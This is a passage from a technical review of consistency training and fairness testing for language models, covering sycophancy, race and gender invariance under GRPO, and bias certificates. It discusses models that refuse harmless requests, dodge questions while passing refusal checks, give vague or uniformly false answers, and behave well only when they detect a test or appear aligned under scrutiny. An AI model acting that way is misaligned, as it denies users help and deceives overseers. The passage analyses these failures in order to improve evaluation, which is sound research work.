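They also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Selection cannot reduce the rate of misalignment if η never falls as s rises, and cannot increase it if η never rises. As an extreme example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the model is more confident in every one of them than in any honest answer. The most confident of three answers is honest only if all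 three are, so the rate of sycophancy among the chosen answers is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the model were instead more confident in every honest answer, the rate would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

In the experiments, η was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points between low and high scores. For sycophancy, a flat η should mean that choosing among answers by score makes little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that selection makes sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the new training answers differ overall from what the model would normally write, but they acknowledge they don't have a complete causal account.

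### The conflict with the Gemini result

BCT made Gemini less sycophantic in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, but it made Africa and Mani's models more sycophantic on average. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Gemini usually gives a good answer to the clean prompt, so training it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt helps. Their own models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that their methods rely on the model behaving well without the cue, and could otherwise train a model to be consistently unsafe.

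The reasoning is sound in general, but it doesn't fit Africa and Mani's printed example. Their clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for a model to agree with, so the model's answer should be a good target. In the wrapped prompt, the user claims that the answer is 14 and asks "Is this right?" The two prompts are worded differently throughout, whereas Irpan and colleagues added a cue to an otherwise unchanged question. Africa and Mani's versions of BCT and ACT compare the ends of the two prompts, which differ in this example. The disagreement between the studies may therefore come partly from differences in how the pairs were built and the training was implemented.

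### Refusing everyone alike

The easiest way for a chatbot to give the same answer every time is to refuse. Training Gemini with BCT to resist jailbreaks made it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the increase in harmless requests refused to how they chose among training runs, since some milder settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

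Their evaluation recorded only whether Gemini refused, not how good its answers were. They also saw Gemini avoid harmful requests without openly refusing, by playing along with a role but never giving the information, and it did this more often after ACT than after BCT. Dodging is fine when the request is dangerous, but a model that dodged a harmless question could pass a check for refusals without helping the user.

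Vague answers also score well on consistency. Suppose a model's answers include a drug, a dose and a duration, and each detail matches in 95% of prompt pairs, independently of the others. All three then match in 0.95³, or about 86%, of pairs. If every answer is "Please see a doctor", all pairs match. Leaving out details therefore raises the consistency score, and the increase is larger when the output relation compares more details.

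### Lies told to everyone, and behaviour under observation

Suppose a shopping assistant tells every customer that a heater has no known faults, although the manufacturer has recalled it. Customers who word the question differently, state opposite opinions or give different names all get the same false answer, so every prompt pair passes. To detect the problem, as with flattery given to everyone, a tester needs a standard from outside the model, in this case knowledge of the recall.

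A model that behaves well only when it detects a test violates a relational specification. R pairs two copies of a request that differ only in whether the model is being observed, and S requires the same behaviour in both. One run in which the model behaves well and one in which it doesn't are enough to show a violation. However, the unobserved run is hard to obtain. Testers can change the signs of a test in the prompt, but they don't directly control whether the model treats a conversation as a test. If the model still takes the supposedly natural prompt for a test, it behaves well in both runs, and the pair passes without testing the requirement.

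Developers could instead replay records of real conversations as tests. One arm of each comparison would then be genuine, but the tests would cover only situations that users have already brought up, so they may miss harmful behaviour that depends on a rare opportunity. The replay may also differ from the original in ways the model can detect, such as the date or which tools respond.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty. They consider whether strong consistency training could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, including how people train and test it. Such a model could be better at recognizing oversight and might have a consistent policy of appearing aligned under scrutiny. They reply that models trained to describe their own behaviour faithfully should be easier to oversee, and that deception becomes harder to sustain when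 the consistency requirements cover a varied enough set of situations. That reply depends on the set including situations the model doesn't recognize as tests, which are the hardest to collect.

Africa and Mani didn't test deceptive models. They expect deception to be a coherent, goal-directed fault, which by their explanation is the kind that consistency training tends to strengthen.

### Adding accuracy on one arm

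One way to rule out many of these vacuous solutions is to measure accuracy on the clean prompts as well as agreement between the arms. If the clean answer is right and the wrapped answer matches it, the wrapped answer is right too. The wrapped answer can therefore be wrong only if the clean answer was wrong or the two answers disagree, which gives

P(wrapped answer right) ≥ P(clean answer right) − P(answers disagree)

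Suppose a model answers 90% of clean prompts correctly, and its clean and wrapped answers disagree on 4% of pairs. Then at most 10% + 4% = 14% of the wrapped answers can be wrong, so its wrapped accuracy is at least 86%. It is exactly 86% if, in every pair that disagrees, the clean answer is right and the wrapped answer is wrong.

The bound saves a lot of labelling, because a tester who has measured clean accuracy once can try a hundred cues on the same questions and only needs to count the disagreements for each. The bound also works with estimates from samples. If a tester is 95% confident that clean accuracy is at least 88% and 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most 6%, then wrapped accuracy is at least 82% with at least 90% confidence.

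The bound holds only if the cue does not change the right answer and the output relation never matches a right answer with a wrong one. A relation that treats "an antibiotic" and "doxycycline" as the same answer can break the bound, because "an antibiotic" may be acceptable for a patient who should not take doxycycline. The bound is also weak when models are fairly inconsistent. After the on-policy training that Han and colleagues tested, 10% to 13% of pairs still disagreed, so the bound would guarantee only that wrapped accuracy is within 10 to 13 percentage points of clean accuracy.

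### Requiring some answers to change

A tester can also include pairs whose answers must differ. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and that of 48 and 20 is 4, so a model that gives both questions the same answer must be wrong at least once. For a model that marks essays, the tester could insert twenty spelling mistakes into an essay and require a lower mark, without knowing the correct mark for either version.

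Such pairs catch constant answers, and they also catch blanket refusals if the relation requires a definite answer in both arms. They don't establish that the answers are right, because a relabelled model may still change its answers whenever it should. The table shows how five faulty models would do on yes-or-no questions under each requirement.

| Model | Same answer when only a cue changes | Right answers to clean prompts | Different answers when the facts change |
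|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always says "yes" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always gives the wrong answer | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Tells everyone the same lie about one product | Passes | Fails if the questions cover the product | Fails only if the pairs cover the product |
| Behaves well only when it detects a test | Passes if both arms look like tests | Passes | Passes |

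### Training for helpfulness at the same time

Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that their own proposal could lead to vacuous solutions, since a model trained only to be consistent could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest either training for consistency together with the usual objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training at the end and penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

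The ParaRel experiments support the first remedy, since BERT-base lost most of its accuracy only when Elazar and colleagues dropped the ordinary training objective. How well it works depends on the weight λ that developers give to consistency. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal or a wrong answer scores 0, and each disagreement subtracts λ. A model that is right 90% of the time and disagrees with itself on 4% of pairs scores 0.9 − 0.04λ on average, so refusing every question scores higher only if λ is above 22.5. But on a hard question, where the model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, half of all pairs disagree. The model then averages 0.5 − 0.5λ, so refusing scores higher whenever λ is above 1. A joint objective can therefore prevent a model from refusing everything but still teach it to avoid hard questions, and this may not show up in the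 average scores.

Penalizing a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour works only if that behaviour was good. It would have kept Africa and Mani's models close to their original level of sycophancy. Rewards for helpfulness can also favour the wrong answers. Africa and Mani also had the models write several answers to each prompt, then trained them on the one a separate reward model rated best. Sycophancy did not fall in 18 of 20 runs, although the average increase was only 1.5 points. Pres and colleagues advise using human feedback sparingly, because consistency training that relies on it inherits its faults. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training begins and testing the model again afterwards, especially when its size has changed.

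## Swapping race and gender in a request, and when the answer should change

A model should usually ignore an unsupported opinion or a suggested answer. It is harder to specify how it should treat a user's race or gender, which shouldn't affect an explanation of mortgages but can matter for a question about health risks. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a study done mostly at Meta, Demir, Shen and colleagues tried to train a model to ignore race and gender where they are irrelevant while keeping its ability to use them where they matter.

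### Building and labelling the pairs

Demir and colleagues took requests from four public datasets, which cover health questions, everyday requests to assistants and facts about public figures. They turned these into prompt pairs as follows:

1. A language model, Kimi K2.5, looks for the main person in the request. Requests that don't involve a person go into a separate set.
2. If the request already states the person's race or gender, the model swaps it. Otherwise it adds a short description. This gives a black and a white version, or a female and a male version, which differ only in the description and the grammar it requires.
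3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks that both versions are natural and answerable, and then labels the pair.

The result was 1,636 race pairs and 946 gender pairs, plus 725 requests without a person.

| Label | Pairs | What a good model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Gives the same advice with the same depth, tone and assumed ability, though names and pronouns may differ | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
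| Dependent | 379 | Uses the race or gender | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either of these | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is labelled dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must name different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request is about a resource that differs between groups. The labeller must cite the content that would differ. Unclear cases are labelled agnostic, and positively framed requests are labelled invariant by default. Demir and colleagues developed this policy with domain experts, but a language model applied it.

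In the template from Pres and colleagues, the labels determine which pairs belong to R. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that assigning these labels is a contestable value judgement. They plan to release the prompt pairs but withhold the data splits and scoring rubrics, because they don't want to claim to know which requests should get the same answer. Their worry is reasonable, but withholding these materials makes the results harder to check.

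Some of the labels look arguable. For example, the study treats a request for Disneyland rides that a ten-year-old boy (or girl) would enjoy as invariant. But a parent who mentions the child's gender may want the assistant to take it into account, and the study classes gift recommendations, which are quite similar, as agnostic.

Another problem with race pairs is that English text seldom mentions that someone is white. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) had models classify the sentiment of sentences that differed only in the race they named. Most of the models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences were about white people. The researchers suspect this happens because phrases like "White president" are rare in training text, not because the models have a real bias against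 white people. Those models are small and old, but one of the requests in the Meta study is about helping "white grandma" find a Medicare plan, which is odd in the same way. Unusual wording may be part of the reason a model answers the two requests in a pair differently.

### Why a reward model prefers different answers for different groups

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the answers that a language model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

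−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale.

Demir and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers (16 in this study), subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels out a constant bonus for all answers to one prompt, but not a preference for a certain kind of answer to that prompt.

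To see which of these the reward model had, the researchers scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt. They used only answers without words that would have to change with the person's race or gender. The same answer scored higher under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%.

| Average difference in score for the same answer | White minus black | Male minus female |
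|---|---|---|
| All answers | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Answers the model wrote for the white or male version | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers the model wrote for the black or female version | +0.153 | +0.088 |

For race, the last two rows average about 0.24, which is a constant preference for the white version that GRPO cancels. Half the difference between the rows, about 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus is about 0.15. GRPO does not cancel the bonus, so training rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

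The constant preference may have an innocent cause. The reward model may treat an answer that never mentions race as incomplete when the user has pointedly said that they are black, but as normal when the user is white. Even so, a language model trained with such a reward model would learn to bring up race for black users.

### Four training objectives

Each of the four objectives adds something to GRPO that connects the two arms. Let x and x′ be the female and male versions of a prompt, and let y and y′ be the model's respective answers.

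*Response matching* trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability under x and x′ after the same partial answer. The training loss includes the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. This term also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she".

*Reward symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts. A program τ first rewrites the answer for the other person, turning "She can call her doctor" into "He can call his doctor", and the answer's reward is

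½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Averaging the two scores lowers the reward for an answer that scores well only under its own prompt. But an answer with a large gap between its scores can still get a higher reward than a consistent one. For example, an answer with scores of 10 and 2 gets a reward of 6, more than an answer with two scores of 5.

*Reward expectation matching* minimizes ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to prompts x and x′. It doesn't constrain how the answers are worded. Its weakness is that the prompts differ, so a gap between μ and μ′ may only reflect a difference in scale.

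*Transformed reward expectation matching* removes the difference in scale by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. Would the answers written for the man score as well as the answers written for the woman, if τ rewrote them for her? The same comparison is then made for the man. The loss is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over the model's answers. Suppose the average scores are these:

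| | Under the female prompt | Under the male prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the woman | 6.0 | 6.2, after rewriting |
| Answers written for the man | 5.0, after rewriting | 7.0 |

Under the female prompt, the answers generated for the woman score 1.0 higher than those generated for the man. Under the male prompt, the man's answers score 0.8 higher than the woman's, so the loss is ½(1.0²) + ½(0.8²) = 0.82. If the reward model added 2 points to every answer under the male prompt, both gaps would stay the same. The untransformed version compares 6.0 under the female prompt with 7.0 under the male prompt, so its gap would grow from 1 to 3 even though no answer had changed.

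GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues derive one from the gradient of this loss. For answer i to the female prompt, let rᵢ be its score and sᵢ its score under the male prompt after rewriting. Let r′ and s′ be the corresponding scores of the answers to the male prompt, m the average over a group, and m₋ᵢ the average that leaves out answer i. The training reward is

zᵢ + α{ −[m₋ᵢ(r) − m(s′)] · [rᵢ − m₋ᵢ(r)] + [m(r′) − m₋ᵢ(s)] · [sᵢ − m₋ᵢ(s)] }

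Here zᵢ is the ordinary GRPO reward and α, which the study set to 0.1, controls the strength of the correction. Leaving out answer i prevents its score from affecting both the estimated gap and its own weight, which would bias the update.

An answer tailored to women might score 6.5 under the female prompt and 6.0 after it is rewritten for the man. Using the averages in the table, its correction is 0.1 × (−1.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × −0.2), or about −0.07. A more general answer that scores 5.8 and 6.8 gets 0.1 × (−1.0 × −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about +0.07. Training therefore shifts toward answers that would serve either person.

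However, the loss measures only average scores. Suppose the model recommends fixed-rate mortgages to women and variable-rate mortgages to men, and the reward model gives both recommendations the same score under either prompt. Both gaps are then zero, and the model can keep giving different advice by gender. The program τ is also limited. It swaps words from a list, so it leaves names unchanged, and it changes every gendered word in an answer, including words about other people.

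### What training did to the gaps

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that don't refer to people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, once with plain GRPO and once with each of the four objectives.

Plain GRPO made the answers more helpful, as scored by the reward model, but widened the differences between groups. It had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions where the right answer is to treat two groups alike. All four objectives reached a similar reward with smaller gaps, but the gaps still grew compared with the starting model, which was the most even-handed but unhelpful.

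Transformed reward expectation matching did best when language models judged free-form answers. With this method, answers written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than rewritten answers from the other arm.

The printed samples show what the differences look like in text. Each pair's score, out of 100, is that of the arm the judges rated lower.

| Request | Training | What differed | Score |
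|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a male or female change-management executive | Response matching | The woman's duties included being an "Inclusion Champion" | 26.6 |
| Fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage, for a man or woman | Reward symmetrization | Only the woman read that fixed rates were a "safer choice" for women | 68.8 |
| Medicare plan for a white or black grandmother | Plain GRPO | Only the black grandmother needed "culturally competent" support | 46.9 |
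| The same Medicare request | Transformed reward expectation matching | Little of substance | 95.3 |

The researchers chose these samples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

Multiple-choice tests missed some of the problems that appeared in open text. Response matching did well on these tests but poorly in open text, because it kept single tokens similar while the two answers diverged over several paragraphs. On BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, even plain GRPO looked unbiased, although its scores had fallen on all four criteria for free text. The other two multiple-choice tests showed that plain GRPO had made the model worse.

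Each judge of the free-text answers saw only one answer and had to estimate how it would have assessed the same response if the person's race or gender were different, so two answers that recommend different things could both score well if each looked sensible alone. The three judges also agreed only modestly. On invariant pairs they gave identical scores 81.0% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was 0.26 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

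Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, showed their judge the answers for all groups together, with three answers per group to account for random variation. The judge also rated whether the attribute was relevant to the question, so that justified differences would not count as bias. In one example, a co-founder asks for an email proposing how to split a company's shares among three people. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male user and an equal 33% for a female one. All the models they examined showed some bias, GPT-5 the least. The researchers selected the benchmark's questions for provoking biased answers, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

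The best evidence on ordinary use comes from OpenAI. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names and found that biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. This seems to contradict the Meta result, but Demir and colleagues started from a model deliberately trained on text without people, so it had little bias to lose. They also stated race or gender outright, which is a much stronger cue than a name, and they used one publicly available reward model. Whether reinforcement learning increases bias probably depends on the reward and on how biased the model was to begin with.

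### Questions where groups should get different answers

A model that ignores race and gender completely would pass every invariance test. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on the assumption that models should treat groups alike. They built eight sets of 2,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between two groups and half of which require treating them equally. Some of the questions are factual. For example, if a shop bans headwear, US law lets it reject an applicant who wears a baseball cap but may require it to accommodate one who wears a hijab. Others depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts.

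Let A be the number of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group, and let W be the number of questions requiring equal treatment on which it still picks a group.

- Difference awareness is A/1,000, the share of justified distinctions that the model makes.
- Contextual awareness is A/(A + W), which falls when the model also makes distinctions that aren't justified.

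GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely more than 0.75 on these measures. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to avoid bias, difference awareness nearly always fell, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

This still happens with newer models. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the four sets that depend on values. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the recruitment questions. The last column follows from the study's other results.

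| Prompt | Correct when a distinction is right | Correct when equal treatment is right |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44.0% |
| Request for an unbiased answer without stereotypes | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Model first decides whether groups should matter | 89.7% | 14.0% |
| Researchers supply that decision | 91.6% | 80.2% |

When asked to be unbiased, the model recommended equal treatment almost every time. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, since a model that always gives that answer is right on half the questions without telling the two kinds apart. GLM-5.1 reacted differently, and its difference awareness rose from 13.1% to 50.5% on a set of questions about offensive phrases.

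The third row is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. It had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but here it worked largely by making the model treat group differences as relevant almost everywhere. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna classified 96.7% of questions as ones where groups should matter, when the right figure was 50%. The model did much better when the researchers classified the questions for it. When equal treatment is right, that classification provides most of the answer, but the results still suggest that the model's main difficulty is identifying which pairs belong to R.

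A low score on these sets may also reflect a disagreement over values. Many people oppose race-conscious recruitment, and a model whose answers reflect that view would score low even if it interpreted the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept.

Demir and colleagues tested whether a model can learn both behaviours by training it on invariant and dependent requests together and applying their objectives only to the invariant pairs. The model partly learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. The judges rated its answers to dependent requests about as good as before training, while plain GRPO made them worse. But after transformed reward expectation matching, the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that require a distinction than it did after plain GRPO. On DiscrimEval, the gap ended at the same level under every method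 they tried.

### Which differences are legitimate

Under the Meta study's criterion of causal relevance, an attribute may change the answer only if it matters to the task. This works well for lists of filmmakers but less well for the mortgage example. The model justified its advice to the woman by claiming that women have lower average incomes and more career breaks. Income matters to the choice of a mortgage, so there is a causal path from gender to the answer. But the relevant income is this user's, which the assistant could ask about. A stricter criterion would forbid using the attribute as a stand-in for information the user can easily supply.

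Another possible criterion is what the user asked for. Someone who asks for savings programmes run by black organizations should get them, and someone who has told an assistant that they keep kosher should get suitable recipes without repeating it each time. In both cases, the user has chosen the personalization. Personalization is harder to justify when the system infers the preference. For example, ChatGPT sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names. Eloundou and colleagues point out that names don't reliably reveal a person's background, which is a reason to ignore them, but also that guessing may give the average user a more useful answer.

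A third approach is to require equal quality and let the content differ. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara attached a short profile of the user to multiple-choice questions and, according to Eloundou and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Simpler explanations might suit these users better, but the answers should be just as accurate. In their own study, Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity between groups of names.

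Political requests also need this criterion. An essay in favour of a tax cut and an essay against it cannot have the same content, but a fair assistant should be equally willing to write both and argue them equally well. Anthropic tests its Claude models for political even-handedness with such pairs. The output relation compares effort and quality, so someone has to define "equally good" for cases where one side may have better evidence.

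Two answers can be equally accurate and well written but still reflect a stereotype, as when Mary and John ask the same question about careers and the assistant suggests nursing to her and medicine to him. Eloundou and colleagues therefore measured harmful stereotypes separately from quality. For each pair of answers, they had a language model judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, without telling it who had received which. Their measure is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the share that reverse it. If the assistant suggests nursing and medicine equally often to everyone, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype by chance and a quarter reverse it, so the result is zero.

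The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over random English prompts. It was higher for story requests, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Biases in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out in the net rate, as with average accuracy. The judge agreed less well with human raters for race than for gender.

### A user's opinion as evidence

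A fourth criterion is evidential weight, meaning that an input should change the answer as much as it changes what is probably true. This criterion applies most directly to sycophancy, because a user's opinion can be evidence.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. The user says the answer is B. If the user is right with probability q and spreads any errors evenly over the three wrong options, Bayes' rule gives

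P(B) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)/3)

| Answer | Before | User right 80% of the time | User right 35% of the time | User right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 19% | 53% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 9% | 10% |

A user who is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so their saying B should not change the probabilities the model gives each option. A user who is right 80% of the time is 12 times as likely to say B when B is correct as when a particular other option is correct, and the model should switch from A to B. A model trained for strict invariance would stay with A and be wrong more often. If the user does worse than guessing, their saying B should lead the model to consider B less likely.

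The usual reply is that an assistant rarely knows how reliable its user is, and that a bare "I think it's B" from a stranger is weak evidence. The example partly supports this, because B overtakes A only if the user is right more than half the time. For an unknown user, q is the average accuracy of the people who might send that message. People who ask a question are often unsure of the answer, which lowers this average. If q is 35%, B's probability should rise to 29%, but the answer should still be A.

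The reply is weaker when the model has information about the user. A model that treated opinions as evidence would respond differently to experts and beginners if it had some reason to believe the claim of expertise. The small models in *When Truth Is Overridden* hardly made this distinction, and the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues tested doesn't teach it, because the training reduces the influence of correct and wrong suggestions alike.

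A tester could replace invariance with an equivariance. Both arms would contain the same question and the same opinion, but one would include a long record of the user being right 80% of the time and the other a record of guessing. In the terms of Yao and colleagues, the opinion should push the log-odds toward B by

ln(3q / (1 − q))

which is 2.48 in the first arm and 0 in the second. Any push above this amount is excess deference, and any push below it is stubbornness.

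This standard requires information that a plain prompt swap does not. The formula assumes that the user's errors are independent of the model's. If both learned the same mistake from the same website, the user's agreement adds little evidence. Repeating an opinion adds none, so a model that switches to B the third time the user says "I think it's B" is not responding to evidence. The model's probabilities also have to be realistic. If it overconfidently starts with 98% on A and 1% on B, the reliable user's opinion raises B to only 11%. The model then keeps its wrong answer even though it gave the opinion the right weight.

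## Sampled answers and statistical certificates of counterfactual bias

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to approve a loan. The model approves a certain application 60% of the time when the applicant is a man and 55% of the time when the applicant is a woman. Running each version once reveals almost nothing about this gap. The two decisions would differ 49% of the time, but they would also differ 48% of the time if the model approved both versions at 60%. Whoever writes a relational specification for sampled answers therefore has to decide what must be equal:

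- *Equal samples.* One answer from each arm must match.
- *Equal distributions of texts.* Every possible text must have the same probability in both arms.
- *Equal distributions of extracted answers.* Every possible decision must have the same probability in both arms, however the model words it.

A model whose answers don't depend on gender at all will still often give different answers to two prompts that differ only in gender, because it samples them at random. Requiring the two answers to have the same distribution lets this model pass, but rules out a harmless model that begins one letter with "Dear Mr Smith" and the other with "Dear Ms Smith". Comparing only the decisions extracted from the answers avoids both problems but misses other differences in the text, such as a colder tone toward women.

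### Total variation distance and coupling

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over every possible answer y. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no answer is possible under both. For the loan decisions, it is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The distance also equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If two distributions of letters are 0.05 apart, the probability that a letter has a given feature, such as an approval or a mention of children, differs by at most 5 percentage points between the arms.

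A coupling is a way of drawing both answers together that leaves the distribution of each answer unchanged. Drawing the answers independently is one coupling. Another uses the same random number u between 0 and 1 for both answers, approving the man if u is below 0.60 and the woman if u is below 0.55.

| Coupling | Approves both | Approves only the man | Approves only the woman | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
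| Independent draws | 33% | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| Shared random number | 55% | 5% | 0% | 40% |

Under any coupling, the answers differ at least as often as the total variation distance. The shared random number reaches this minimum of 5%.

The approval rates don't determine which coupling is right. The 5-point gap doesn't depend on the coupling, but a claim that the model would have approved this particular woman if she had been a man does. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) builds a causal model of how a language model picks its tokens. It keeps the random noise fixed while changing the prompt, and one use of the method is to detect bias. Beckers (2026) argues that such methods impose an assumption called counterfactual stability, which is useful for some purposes but not for others. Roughly, the assumption is that a new prompt can turn a rejection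 into an approval only if it makes approval more likely relative to rejection. These methods also require access to the sampling process, so testers can't use them on most commercial models.

Coupling is harder for long texts. Suppose both arms produce 200 tokens and, if all earlier tokens match, the best coupling of the next token leaves a 1% chance that it differs. The full texts then match with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After the first difference, the model is continuing two different texts, so sharing random numbers may no longer make their tokens match.

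The 87% is only an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions of texts. If one arm has a 1% chance at every position of using a word the other arm never uses, the distance is the full 87%. But suppose the model picks every token independently from the same two words, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in one arm and 51% and 49% in the other. Even under the best coupling of each token, the two arms' tokens differ 1% of the time, but the distance between the distributions of 200-token texts is only about 11%.

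In either case, the final decisions may have identical distributions. For example, the model may approve 60% of applications in both arms and differ only in how it words its explanations. The distance between the extracted answers can never exceed the distance between the texts, but it can be zero even when the texts differ.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

At a temperature of 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), attributes this to varying batch sizes. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.

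Batch size can affect a model's output because it can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding can make the total depend on that order. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may change with it. Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, gives an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), where 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

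Marks of 7 and 5 from the essay marker at temperature 0 therefore don't prove sycophancy unless the tester controls the server, because other users' requests may have affected one of the marks. Doing the calculations in the same order for every batch size prevents this but slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the version from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable at higher temperatures. Using the same seed in both arms is one way to couple them, though not necessarily the best.

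Even when a model's answer at temperature 0 is repeatable, it shows only the most likely decision, not its probability. Changing an applicant's gender from male to female changes the decision if it lowers the probability of approval from 51% to 49%, but not if it lowers it from 95% to 55%. In the second case, a model that samples its answers would reject women nine times as often as men.

### Certifying a model step by step

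Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, developed a certificate for sampled answers. It requires only the ability to send prompts to a model, so it also works on closed models. They define counterfactual bias as differences in meaning between answers that result from changing the demographic group in the prompt. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. For example, two prompts ask the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
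2. Draw a prefix at random from a chosen distribution and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. Give each prompt to the model separately and record one answer. The study used a temperature of 1.
4. Have a judge compare the answers and output 0 if it finds no bias and 1 if it does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new prefixes. The study collected n = 50 results for each certificate.
6. Count the unbiased results, k, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

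The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes probabilities that would make the observed count of unbiased results, k, very surprising. Its lower end is the probability at which k or more unbiased results would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If 45 of 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97. If all 50 are unbiased, it runs from 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93, to 1, so it still allows a failure rate of up to about 7%.

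If a tester needs only an upper bound on the violation rate, the 95% confidence bound from n independent pairs without a violation is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 300 pairs in the essay example, this is 0.99%. A single violation among them would raise it to about 1.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a slightly weaker bound because it divides the 5% between the two ends of the interval.

| Pairs, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Same, from the two-sided interval |
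|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |

These figures assume independent pairs. Suppose a tester instead writes 100 versions of each of three questions, and the model treats all versions of a question alike. The 300 pairs then give only three independent results, and the upper bound is 63%.

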